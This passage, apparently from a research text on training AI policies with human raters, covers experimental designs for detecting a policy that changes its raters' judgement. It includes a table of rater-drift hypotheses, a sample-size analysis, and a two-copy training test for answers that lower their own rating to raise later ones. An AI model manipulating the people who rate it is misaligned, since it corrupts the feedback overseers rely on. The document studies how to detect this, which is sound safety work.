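| Fixed bias only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Raters get tired or careless on the job | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| This policy has made raters more trusting | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Raters have learned this policy's tricks | 60% | 60% | 45% |

The correct verdict on each answer must be known, because experienced raters may differ from new ones for good reasons. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives well and worse if it drives badly, so a rater who has watched the car for a month may rightly prefer a different route than a newcomer would.

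Such a study would need about 350 independent judgements per group to detect a rise in acceptance from 60% to 70% at the usual standards (80% power at the 5% level). But judgements by one person tend to resemble each other. If each rater judged 20 answers and those judgements had a correlation of 0.1, each group would need about 1,000 judgements, or roughly 50 raters. Even then, a policy that misleads only a few susceptible people could barely change the average, and raters' ordinary inconsistency would make small effects harder to detect.

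Even a clear difference among raters accustomed to the suspect policy would show only that its outputs had changed them. The policy might have benefited from that change by luck. To test whether it did, a developer could train two copies of a policy on the same prompts, with each rater judging a series of ten answers. For each answer, one copy would get credit for that answer's rating and all later ratings in the series, and the other only for that answer's rating.

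The most informative result would be an early answer that became more common only in the first copy and that lowered its own rating while raising later ones. A policy that exploits only a fixed bias would gain nothing from the lower early rating.
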